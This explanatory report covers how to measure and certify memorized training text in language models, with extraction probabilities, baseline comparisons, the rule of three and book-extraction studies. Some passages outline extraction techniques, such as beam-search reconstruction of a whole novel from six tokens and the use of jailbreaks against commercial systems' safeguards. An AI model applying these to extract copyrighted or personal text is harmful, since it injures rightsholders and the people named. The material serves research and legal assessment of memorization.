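*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in experiments with unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget a text. After unlearning, the models rarely produced long verbatim passages, but a rating framework called PSALM still scored their outputs as highly similar in narrative voice, characters or plot. The paper concludes that a model can pass every overlap test and still "tell the same story in the same way". A high score doesn't establish infringement, since copyright does not protect style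 as such. But a certifier who used only edit distance should claim only that the model does not produce near-verbatim copies. Software can check millions of outputs for such copies, and people can then read the borderline ones.

### Access and attempts

A chat user sees only the text that the system returns. Someone who can also see the output probabilities can calculate a passage's extraction probability without waiting for the passage to appear. Someone with the weights can also choose the method for picking tokens.

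Beam search keeps several promising continuations at every step and returns the most probable one it has found. Lemley and Cooper report that such methods can often extract a near-verbatim passage in one attempt, even if random sampling would produce it only once in a thousand attempts. A passage that is hard to extract through a chat window can therefore be easy to extract from downloaded weights, because anyone who has the weights can choose the search method.

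In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB says that an evaluation of anonymity should also consider direct access to the model, and that regulators should consider its unintended disclosure. A claim that covers only access through a chat window would therefore be too narrow.

The claim must be just as precise about what kind of attempt it covers. Lemley and Cooper cite experiments in which researchers needed jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a system's restrictions, to extract books from GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. "One hundred attempts" means little unless the claim also specifies whether they include jailbreaks and how much of the protected text the prompt may contain.

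For the number of attempts there is a simple formula. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This assumes the same prompt and settings each time. If the prompts differ, each has its own probability of success, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Under greedy decoding, repeating a prompt does not, in principle, raise the chance of success, because the same prompt always gives the same output.

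Without a limit on n, the number of attempts, the claim would cover more attempts than anyone could make. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues consider a passage with an extraction probability of 10⁻²¹. A 95 percent chance of extracting it would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. They therefore call a passage extractable only relative to a fixed number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, although the evidence indicated that the model had memorized 68.5 percent of it.

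The claim also has to define whose attempts count. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books* gives the example of a million users who each enter the same prompt once. If the extraction probability is 0.1 percent, any one user is very unlikely to see the passage, but about 1,000 of them will. Conversely, a lone attacker who succeeds once in a thousand attempts may not know which output is the real text. Someone looking for a stranger's address, unlike a rightsholder, has no original to check against.

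### The highest acceptable probability

A limit δ on the overall chance of success in n attempts implies a much lower limit on p, the chance of success in each attempt. Solving the formula for p gives 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n), which is roughly δ/n when δ is small. To keep the overall chance below 1 percent over 10,000 attempts, a developer needs an extraction probability of no more than about one in a million per attempt.

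Developers should not borrow this limit from research on memorization. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books* counts a passage as extracted only if its probability is at least 0.1 percent. The researchers set that threshold high to avoid claiming memorization where there was none, and they note that copyright law may need a different one. A passage at 0.09 percent would not count as extracted in their study, yet 10,000 attempts would almost certainly produce it at least once.

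### The baseline

Some text is predictable whether or not a model has trained on it. Given "forty-one, forty-two, forty-three", any competent model will continue the sequence. If a children's book contains that sequence, the model can reproduce 50 tokens of the book perfectly without having trained on it. The ideal test compares the model with a second one, trained in the same way on the same data minus the book. If both continue the sequence equally well, training on the book made no difference to the first model's ability to reproduce the passage.

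Training a second large model for every protected work would be far too expensive, so researchers use a substitute. Cooper and colleagues run the same procedure on the same model with comparable texts that it cannot have trained on, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training data ended. They then rank the suspected training passage among these N comparison texts by calculating

(1 + the number of comparison texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

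The score is usually the passage's extraction probability. A small result means hardly any unseen text is as easy to generate as the passage, which is evidence of memorization. With 5,000 comparison texts, the smallest possible result is 1 in 5,001, or about 0.02 percent.

They applied this to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. When given 50 tokens from a training passage, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens 7.54 percent of the time. The rate for unseen passages was 1.84 percent, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74 percent for training passages and 0.04 percent for unseen ones. The 0.04 percent came from a single match, which turned out to be text the model had trained on.

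These results bear on a dispute about how long a match must be. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Xinyue Liu and colleagues fine-tuned commercial models on some books and reported that the models then reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of the text of other books. They counted any run of five words that appeared anywhere in the book, pooling 100 outputs for each excerpt. Cooper notes that this is about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains. The prompts also included detailed summaries of the excerpts. The team removed wording that overlapped with the prompt, but Cooper thinks the summaries may still have revealed some of the text.

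Cooper helped develop the rival measurements, so is hardly a neutral critic. But if 10-token matches need correcting for predictability, five-word matches surely do too. Liu and colleagues ran no comparison on unseen books, so their coverage figures are weak evidence. Cooper accepts that some of their other results, unbroken runs of hundreds of words, are genuine extraction.

Famous quotations are harder to handle than counting sequences. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books* tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole books in copyright, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The only extractable passages were widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. A comparison with unseen prose would correctly show that the model had memorized these lines. Only a comparison with a model trained without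 Coates's book can show that the book need not have been the source, and Phi 4 is roughly such a model.

Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose making this kind of comparison the legal test. Under their criterion, an output infringes a work if it could not have been generated without that work in the training data. Let C be the collection of training works and g(C) the set of everything a system trained on it can generate. The outputs that infringe a work c are then those in

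g(C) \ g(C \ {c})

which means everything the system can generate from the full collection but not from the collection without c.

This test can give a different answer from a test of resemblance. An imitation of Cormac McCarthy's prose that copies no sentence might infringe if the system could not have written it without *The Road*, while a close match to an existing work might be permissible if the system could have reached it from other works. Liang and Lu also prove that if highly unusual new works are rare enough, almost everything the system can generate becomes permissible as the collection grows. If such works keep appearing, some outputs may always depend on a single work.

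The proposed criterion would restrict some imitations of style that current law allows. It also treats each output as either possible or impossible, whereas a language model that samples freely gives every text some probability. A certifier would therefore need to compare the probabilities of outputs when the model is trained with and without the work, as a guarantee called near access-freeness does. If the training data includes two editions of a novel, removing only one may change these probabilities very little, so the comparison has to leave out both.

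### One passage in a news archive

Suppose a newspaper's archive is in a model's training data. One article reports a shopkeeper's bankruptcy, and a 50-token passage gives the shopkeeper's name and home address. The passage has an extraction probability of 0.1 percent. Copyright may protect its wording, while data protection law covers the personal details. A certifier could turn the two legal standards into these claims:

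| Choice | "Simple prompts" reading | "All means reasonably likely" reading |
|---|---|---|
| Protected unit | The passage, in all its copies | The shopkeeper's name and address |
| Likeness | Near-verbatim | Any wording that gives both |
| Access | Chat window | Automated queries |
| Attempts | 10 plain requests | 10,000 requests |
| Highest acceptable probability | 5 percent | 1 percent |
| Baseline | A model trained without the article | A model trained without any record of the address |
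| Chance of at least one success | About 1 percent | More than 99.9 percent |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The baseline is close to zero in both columns because no model could guess an obscure address. The last probabilities come from the formula, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰ is about 0.01 and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.99995. At a thousand queries per second, the 10,000 requests would take ten seconds, so it would be hard to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to make them.

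The example favours the developer because it uses 0.1 percent in both columns. Under the data protection reading, a reply that gives the address in different words would also count, so the true probability there is at least as high. The example also assumes that every prompt works equally well. A plain question about the shopkeeper would have a different extraction probability from a prompt that quotes the article's opening words, and a certifier should measure both.

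Whether the model passes also depends on the number of attempts. With a 5 percent limit, it stops passing at the 52nd attempt, and GEMA made up to 176 attempts with one prompt against Suno.

### Who makes the choices

Researchers can settle how to calculate an extraction probability, which comparison texts are suitable, and how long a match must be before it is good evidence of memorization. They can also say which measure of string similarity best approximates a given legal concept of similarity. The developer decides what access people have to the model by publishing the weights or keeping them private.

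Only a court or legislator can decide how much similarity is unlawful, how many attempts are reasonable, whose attempts count, what chance of success is legally acceptable, and whether an output is excused because it was predictable. Predictability may not be an excuse in data protection, since the EDPB is also concerned about inaccurate personal data that a model has inferred statistically.

American courts have little precedent for setting the acceptable probability. The closest cases Lemley and Cooper could find concern video games and a garden. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District*, a federal appeals court held that a living garden changes too much to be fixed, as copyright protection requires. Lemley and Cooper think that ruling went too far, because planting and care make a garden's development largely reproducible. They also expect a court to find that a game that generates planets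 as players arrive doesn't contain those planets beforehand.

This uncertainty makes no difference for many works, because they either come out of a model at the first attempt or don't appear after tens of thousands. The legal threshold matters for works in between, which take hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper ask in what sense a model that takes 1,000 attempts to produce a text contains that text and not the other 999 outputs.

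Until courts decide, a certifier has to choose the values and publish them with the result. The extraction probability of each protected unit, for each kind of prompt, is also worth publishing alongside the pass or fail, so that anyone can apply the formula with a different number of attempts or a stricter limit. But changing the likeness rule means comparing the texts again, so the certifier should keep the outputs as well.

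## Measuring how much text can be extracted from a model

Researchers usually measure extraction by giving a model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest. In July 2026 Cooper and colleagues still described this prefix test as the standard metric in research and in the reports developers publish with new models. The standard version uses one attempt per passage and records success or failure. Newer versions calculate the probability that the model will produce the rest of the passage, which is what a certifier needs.

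### The prefix test

The test has four steps:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data.
2. Split it into a prefix of 50 tokens and a continuation of 50.
3. Give the model the prefix and generate 50 tokens by greedy decoding.
4. Count the passage as extracted if all 50 tokens match the original.

The extraction rate is the share of tested passages that count as extracted. The test works best on models that simply continue a text. Developers train chatbots to reply, so a chatbot may comment on the prefix instead of continuing it.

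Much of the early evidence came from *Quantifying memorization across neural language models*, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. They used prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens and found that extraction rates rise with model size, prefix length and the number of times a passage occurs in the training data. Later studies have confirmed these trends on average, but the models in the 2022 paper are long out of date.

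A single greedy attempt, which always picks the most probable token, can miss text that users would often see. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model. After the prefix, the first 36 correct tokens each ranked first, but the 37th ranked second. Greedy decoding therefore departed from the original at that token, and the test recorded a failure. If the software had picked the correct token there, every later correct token would have ranked first and the model would have reproduced the whole passage. With random sampling, the model produced the exact continuation 16.2 percent of the time, or about once in six attempts.

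### Calculating the extraction probability

Hayes and colleagues replace the yes-or-no result with a probability. They run the model once on the prefix and continuation together. At each position in the continuation, they record the probability of the correct next token, given all the correct text before it. Multiplying these 50 probabilities gives the extraction probability. This takes no more compute than the greedy test, because the model doesn't generate any text.

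Suppose every token in the continuation has a probability of 0.9. The extraction probability is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.00515

or about 0.5 percent. Solving the formula for repeated attempts gives the number needed for an even chance of seeing the passage at least once:

n ≥ log(1 − 0.5) / log(1 − 0.00515) ≈ 134.2

So 135 attempts are enough. Small changes in the token probabilities have a very large effect on this number:

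| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 135 |
| 0.8 | 0.0014% | About 49,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.00000000000009% | About 780 trillion |

Token probabilities vary more than this in real passages. A 50-token passage could have three tokens with a probability of only 0.1 each and still have an extraction probability of 0.1 percent, if the other 47 each had a probability of 1.

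Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are in Pythia's training data. The 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia had a greedy rate of 1.3 percent, but with enough attempts it reproduced 9.04 percent of the passages. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 percent.

These higher figures are upper limits that depend on the sampling method. The researchers used top-k sampling with k set to 40, so each token is drawn from the 40 most probable ones. If any correct token ranks 41st or lower, the passage has zero probability, however many attempts are made. A predictable passage can stay within the top 40 even if it was not in the training data, so some of the 9.04 percent may not be memorized.

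To check for this, the researchers ran the same test on spam emails that were not in the training data. When they required only a 10 percent chance of success and allowed a very large number of attempts, the rate was below 1 percent for the unseen emails and above 5 percent for the Enron ones. This is good evidence that most of the difference comes from memorization. But spam is a poor match for office correspondence, so unseen business emails would have been a better comparison.

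The greedy test can also overstate what users see, because users of a product that samples its output may need many attempts to get a passage. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, it took more than 169 attempts per passage before 1.3 percent of passages were almost certain to appear (a probability of 99.9 percent). The choice of test can also change which model ranks as leaking more. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, when measured by the greedy rate, but it leaked less by the probabilistic measure, whatever the number of attempts.

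### Two hundred books and fourteen models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* applies this calculation to whole books. The researchers tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. Meta's Llama models and Pythia are known to have been trained on it. They picked 100 of the 200 books at random. The other 100 included works by the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* and both popular and obscure titles.

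For each book, the software takes a window of 100 tokens, uses the first 50 as the prefix and calculates the probability of the other 50. It then moves the window forward by ten characters and repeats this until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 windows. The windows overlap because outsiders don't know where the developer's software divided the text during training, and a passage may be much easier to extract from one starting point than from another a few words away.

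A continuation counts as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1 percent. This corresponds to an average of about 87 percent per token (the geometric mean), and to an even chance of seeing the text after 693 attempts. The book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation. At the 0.1 percent threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of about 96.3 percent for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers also calculated coverage at stricter thresholds, and compared *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta:

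| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

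All three models were trained on Books3, so having both books in the training data did not determine the result. Size did not determine it either, since Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B but had memorized far less of *Harry Potter*. In general, newer Llama models had memorized more of particular books than older ones of the same size.

Most of the 200 books gave results similar to those for *Sandman Slim*. The researchers extracted almost nothing from David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* except its copyright notice, whichever model they used. For other books, the results varied widely between models. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49.1 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8 percent for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9 percent for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. Nobody outside Alibaba and DeepSeek knows whether those two models trained on the complete novel,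 so this comparison is weak evidence of which training methods are safer.

To test the threshold, the researchers ran the same procedure on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models finished training. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached 0.1 percent. In Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, none of the original text reached a trillionth of the threshold. The coverage figures therefore almost certainly understate how much the models had memorized.

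Cooper and colleagues later used such comparisons to set a separate threshold for each book. They paired each book with a newer one by the same author, removed the newer book's quotations from older works, and used the highest remaining probability in the newer book as the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this measure, the model had memorized 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but effectively none of *Killer Instinct*. These figures do not show how much of the books anyone could extract in practice.

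### Getting a whole book from six tokens

The tester supplies a new prefix from the book for every window, so 96 percent coverage does not mean that anyone can get 96 percent of the book in one piece. The researchers therefore tried to make Llama 3.1 70B write out *Harry Potter* from a single prompt, "Mr. and Mrs. D", which is the first six tokens of the opening chapter.

They used beam search with eight continuations at a time. The software generated 50 tokens, added them to the prompt and generated the next 50. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the software dropped the oldest 50 at every step, so the text from the real book soon disappeared, leaving only the model's own output. When the model produced an end-of-text marker, as it tended to do at the end of a chapter, the software replaced it with the heading "CHAPTER" and the next number.

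The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Most differences were in spacing, capital letters and other formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Beam search involves no randomness, so anyone who repeats the procedure with the same settings should get the same text. The chapter headings gave the model a little outside help, but they contain none of Rowling's prose.

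The researchers had chosen the book because their earlier measurements showed very high probabilities throughout, and they call the result an extreme case. They also set limits on what the wider study shows:

- It covers too few books and models to establish how much memorization there is in general.
- The window test is not a practical way to pirate a book. The tester needs at least half the text for the prefixes, and may need about 1,000 attempts for a single continuation.
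- Failing to extract a book does not show that it was absent from the training data.
- The findings do not settle whether training on copyrighted books is fair use.

They also argue that their results make class actions a poor fit for claims about memorization, since each book has to be tested separately. A certificate would need separate tests for the same reason, because a result for *Sandman Slim* is no evidence about *Harry Potter*, even for the same model.

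Testing every book may be practical. The study took 394 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) for more than 3,000 experiments, or about three hours each. At that rate, running one model on all of Books3 would take roughly 25,000 GPU-days, which a developer with 1,000 processors could finish in under a month. The estimate is rough because the average mixes small and large models, and the largest take longer. But developers of large models have that much computing power, so computing time alone is a weak reason to test only a sample.

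### Measuring near copies

The window test only counts exact continuations. Calculating the probability that the model produces any near copy is harder, because there are so many possible near copies. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, changing at most two tokens in a 50-token passage gives more than a trillion versions. Sampling avoids listing them, but Cooper and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100,000 samples to measure a probability of 0.1 percent reliably, which is impractical even for one passage.

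Their alternative is a modified beam search:

1. Start from the prefix and keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step.
2. Extend each of them with its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates, and keep the best 20.
3. After the last token, keep all 800 candidates and select those within five token edits of the original.
4. Add up the probabilities of the selected candidates.

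The total is a lower bound on the true probability, because it includes only the near copies that the search found. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. It works well for memorized text because such text must stay close to the model's most probable choices. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1 percent can depart from the top-ranked token at no more than nine steps.

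For OLMo 2 32B, they compared four ways of counting on Wikipedia passages from its training data:

| Method | Exact copies only | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most lenient of the four methods finds about four times as many extractable passages as the standard one. Extraction rates for Wikipedia text written after the model was trained stayed near zero under all four, so the extra matches are unlikely to be due to chance.

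The effect on a single passage can be larger. For the *Great Gatsby* passage tested on Llama 1 13B, counting near copies raised the probability of extraction from 14.3 percent to at least 71.6 percent. With the larger Llama 2 70B, 4,324 windows in the novel were extractable, 1,606 of them only when near copies counted. For about four-fifths of those 1,606, the probability of an exact copy was zero. In one of them, the model added a space after a dash, and that version had a probability of 77.7 percent.

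Near copies also affect estimates of how much text someone could extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues found that counting them raised the share of *The Da Vinci Code* extractable within 100,000 attempts from 12.3 to 18.7 percent.

A lower bound is more useful to a claimant than to a developer. If the search finds a probability of 5 percent, the true figure is at least that high, but if it finds nothing, near copies may still exist among the candidates it discarded. A certificate needs an upper bound, which the method can also calculate, but its inventors report that this bound is often loose. A developer can use the search to find problems, then draw many samples for the works that matter most.

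Counting edits in a 50-token window is not enough for long outputs. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) uses near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that reappear in long, nearly matching blocks in the right order. The paper warns against ranking commercial models by its results because the settings differed from model to model.

Coverage figures from different studies may not be comparable either. Cooper points out that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which pooled five-word matches, reported coverage of 20 to 51 percent for 24 combinations of book and model, even though no single output for those combinations matched more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to reproduce. All 24 figures might have been close to zero under the method used in the 200-book study.

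### How the settings change the score

Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. As prefixes grew longer, coverage levelled off for several books and stayed at zero for the original text of a book published after training, so the extra context was revealing memorized text that short prefixes had missed. A certificate based on 50-token prefixes would have seriously understated the risk from someone who owns the novel and can paste in several pages.

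A prefix rarely reaches a commercial product on its own and may come with instructions or with documents that a search tool has found. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested 50,000 passages of web text on three models tuned to follow instructions. They measured each 32-token continuation with nothing before the prefix, with a related document before it, and with an unrelated document before it.

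When a document was added, more passages fell below the extraction threshold than rose above it, but most of the extractable passages remained extractable in all three conditions. A small number crossed the threshold only when a document was present, so a test using bare prefixes would have missed them. Nearly all the changes involved passages close to the threshold. Prefix length had a larger effect. When prefixes were lengthened from 32 to 128 tokens, the number of passages that crossed the threshold in at least one condition rose from 318 to 858 for Llama 3 8B and from 69 to 617 for Falcon 7B.

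Satvaty and colleagues also put the prefix in the models' chat format, with the continuation expected as the assistant's reply. This substantially lowered the measured memorization for every model and prefix length. The weights were the same, so the lower scores reflect a change in the test. A developer who reports only chat-format results should say that they cover only one way of using the model.

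Testing shorter continuations raises the measured extraction rate but gives weaker evidence of memorization. When Cooper and colleagues compared Wikipedia passages with unseen ones, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to count as evidence of memorization, while a 50-token continuation needed only about nine in a million. They then set the false-positive rate at about 0.1 percent and subtracted it from the results. After this correction, 2.64 percent of the 50-token continuations counted as memorized, compared with 1.06 percent of the 10-token ones, although the uncorrected rate had been higher for the shorter length.

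Studies also use different probability thresholds. Satvaty and colleagues counted continuations with a probability above roughly one in nine million, reasoning that an automated attack could make millions of attempts. The 200-book study used a threshold of one in a thousand. Their percentages cannot be compared directly because the thresholds differ, as do the models and texts.

**Sampling settings.** Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.9 at every step and one rival token has the other 0.1. At a temperature of 1 these probabilities are unchanged, and a 50-token passage has an extraction probability of about 0.5 percent. At a temperature of 0.7, the probability of the correct token becomes

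0.9^(1/0.7) / (0.9^(1/0.7) + 0.1^(1/0.7)) ≈ 0.958

and the passage's extraction probability rises to about 12 percent. Six attempts would then give a better than even chance of seeing it, instead of 135. But a lower temperature has the opposite effect at any step where the correct token ranks second, as it did once in the Pythia example. No single temperature is the worst case for every passage. If users can change the setting, the certifier should calculate the probabilities at several values, which is cheap because the same run of the model supplies the numbers for all of them.

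Testing more starting points can only raise a book's coverage, because a character counts as covered if any window succeeds. A developer who tests one window per page will therefore report a lower figure than one who starts a new window every ten characters.

The choice of works matters even more. If a model has memorized one book in every thousand, a random sample of 100 books will contain no memorized books about 90 percent of the time. So although a random sample is the right way to estimate an average, a tester looking for the worst case should start with famous and widely quoted works. The researchers did this for part of their sample because they expected to find more memorization there.

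### A benchmark for ordinary use

All of these tests begin with text from the training data. Most users don't type the first 50 tokens of a training document, so a high score on a prefix test does not show how often they would see protected text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) introduces PropMe, an evaluation that compares prefix attacks with prompts not designed to extract anything.

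PropMe uses five kinds of prompt: an empty prompt, a single common word, an everyday sentence, a sentence on a subject close to the training data, and the first 50 tokens of a training document. For each kind, the researchers generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens and searched the model's entire training data for matches. They did this for three models whose training data is public, including OLMo 3 32B, and tested one of them on two collections.

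Everyday English sentences that appeared whole in the training data were discarded. For OLMo 3, this removed 826 of 2,000 sentences.

Ordinary sentences led to much less copying than prefixes did. The longest match in an output averaged 13 to 18 tokens, compared with 25 to 32 for prefixes. At most 3 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with 14 to 52 for prefixes.

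In three of the four combinations of model and training collection, the model reproduced at least as much training text without a prompt as it did under the prefix attack. For OLMo 3, the average score for near-verbatim overlap was 0.025 without a prompt and 0.009 with prefixes. Most of the copied text was software licences, code and templates that occur many times in the training data. Few rightsholders would sue over a standard licence, but the result shows that a prefix test on a random sample of documents can miss text that the model produces unprompted.

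PropMe summarizes each comparison as

ordinary score / (ordinary score + prefix score)

A value of 0.5 means that both kinds of prompt produce equal amounts of copying. For OLMo 3 without a prompt, the value is 0.025 / 0.034, or about 0.74. The ratio does not measure how much a model copies, since a model that copied a thousand times as much under both conditions would have the same value. Barmina and colleagues therefore also publish the underlying scores and say that PropMe is not a compliance tool. A low ratio does not show that a given document cannot be extracted.

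The method requires the complete training data, so developers can apply it to their own models, but outsiders cannot apply it to most models. Building the searchable index for OLMo 3's data took 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours and produced 52 terabytes of files. With the index, the developer can check any output against everything the model trained on, whereas the 200-book procedure can only check the books that someone chose to test.

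## What a test that finds nothing can prove

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from real user requests, generates one output for each, and finds no protected text in the outputs. The true rate of reproduction may still be above zero, because a rare event can easily not happen in 10,000 attempts. A simple formula gives the highest rate still plausible after such a result.

### The rule of three

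If each attempt reproduces protected text with probability p, the chance that N independent attempts all come out clean is (1 − p)ᴺ. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

For large N, the solution is close to

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

If none of N attempts succeeds, the success rate is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence, a bound known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications. A surgeon who has seen no injuries in 100 operations can rule out only rates above about 3 percent.

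| Clean attempts | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Reproductions this allows in a billion outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A test that finds nothing sets an upper limit on the probability of extraction, and the real probability may be zero. To show with 95% confidence by sampling alone that the probability is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million attempts, none of which extracts the data. For a known passage, calculating the probability from those the model assigns to each token takes far less computation.

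The rule requires independent attempts. Under greedy decoding, 10,000 repetitions of one prompt count as one observation. Sampling 100 outputs from each of 100 prompts is better, but it still tests only 100 prompts, so prompts that reliably reproduce text could make up as much as 3 percent of the total.

The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every copy. If the matching software misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/N.

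Testing many works weakens the result further. If a developer tests 1,000 works separately and each has a true rate exactly at the limit, about 50 will pass by chance. To be 95 percent confident about all 1,000 at once, the developer has to replace the 3 in the formula with about 9.9. Ten thousand failed reconstruction attempts per work then give a limit of about 0.1 percent for each.

### Ordinary users and determined searchers

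The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, and both sides have counted reproductions. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction. That is 1,200 per billion conversations, and the true rate is at most about 1,700 per billion at the same 95 percent confidence. In a separate test, prompts covering 710 of the publishers' works produced more than 68,000 outputs and no reproductions.

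The clean result proves less about any one work, although it sounds stronger. If the outputs were spread evenly, each work had about 96, and finding no reproductions in 96 outputs is still consistent with a reproduction rate of about 3 percent.

The figure from the conversations is reliable only if the sample represents ordinary use. In July 2026 The New York Times (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the figure, arguing that the company had failed to preserve output logs. If the missing conversations differed from the surviving ones, even a large sample would give a biased figure.

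Even a perfect sample of ordinary conversations is poor evidence of what someone could extract by searching for a prompt that works. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 always makes a model output a certain article. A test with 10,000 random prompts will miss it about 90 percent of the time. The rule of three still holds, because it limits only the average rate over prompts like those tested, and one in 100,000 is well below the limit of three in 10,000. But once somebody finds that prompt and posts it online, everyone who uses it gets the article.

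According to Rijo, the publishers' experts searched with more than 250 million prompts, on non-public models and on configurations available only to programmers, and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works. PPC Land reports that the publishers have asserted more than 10.8 million works, so if the percentage refers to all of them, the experts may have obtained parts of up to about 280,000.

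In a related case brought by authors, searches for individual books found verbatim passages that usage logs did not show. Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026) reports that logs from Microsoft's assistant Copilot showed no verbatim reproduction for 202 of the 212 books at issue. The authors' expert nevertheless obtained 437 verbatim passages from 43 of the 212, so at least 33 of those 43 books were among the 202 with no reproduction in the logs. The comparison would be stronger if the expert used the same models and settings as Copilot's customers.

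### Books from four commercial systems

*Extracting books from production language models*, published in January 2026, tested four commercial systems: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. In August and September 2025, the researchers tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them in copyright in the United States. Most were books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, so the sample favored books that were likely to be extractable. In the main experiments, the only text they supplied from each book was a short opening passage. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and extracted nothing.

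They scored the outputs by near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the runs of words that appear in both the book and the output, in the same order.
2. Join runs separated by no more than two words, then discard any shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs if they are separated by no more than ten words, then discard any shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words that are left, m, and divide by the number of words in the book, |B|.

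So

nv-recall = m / |B|

The gaps must also be of similar length in both texts, and the words in them don't count towards m. Suppose an output reproduces 60 words of a 1,000-word story, changes one word and reproduces the next 50. The two runs join to make 110 matching words, so nv-recall is 11 percent. If the output also contains a separate run of 80 words from the story, the score doesn't change, because 80 is below the minimum.

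Because these rules are strict, a high score is convincing evidence of extraction. But a developer can't use a score of zero as evidence that training data can't be extracted, since an output with several 80-word passages copied exactly from the training data could still get that score.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

| System | nv-recall | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of main run |
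|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Only Claude and GPT-4.1 had safeguards that initially prevented the experiment, and these did not always work. The settings differed between systems, so the table is not a ranking.

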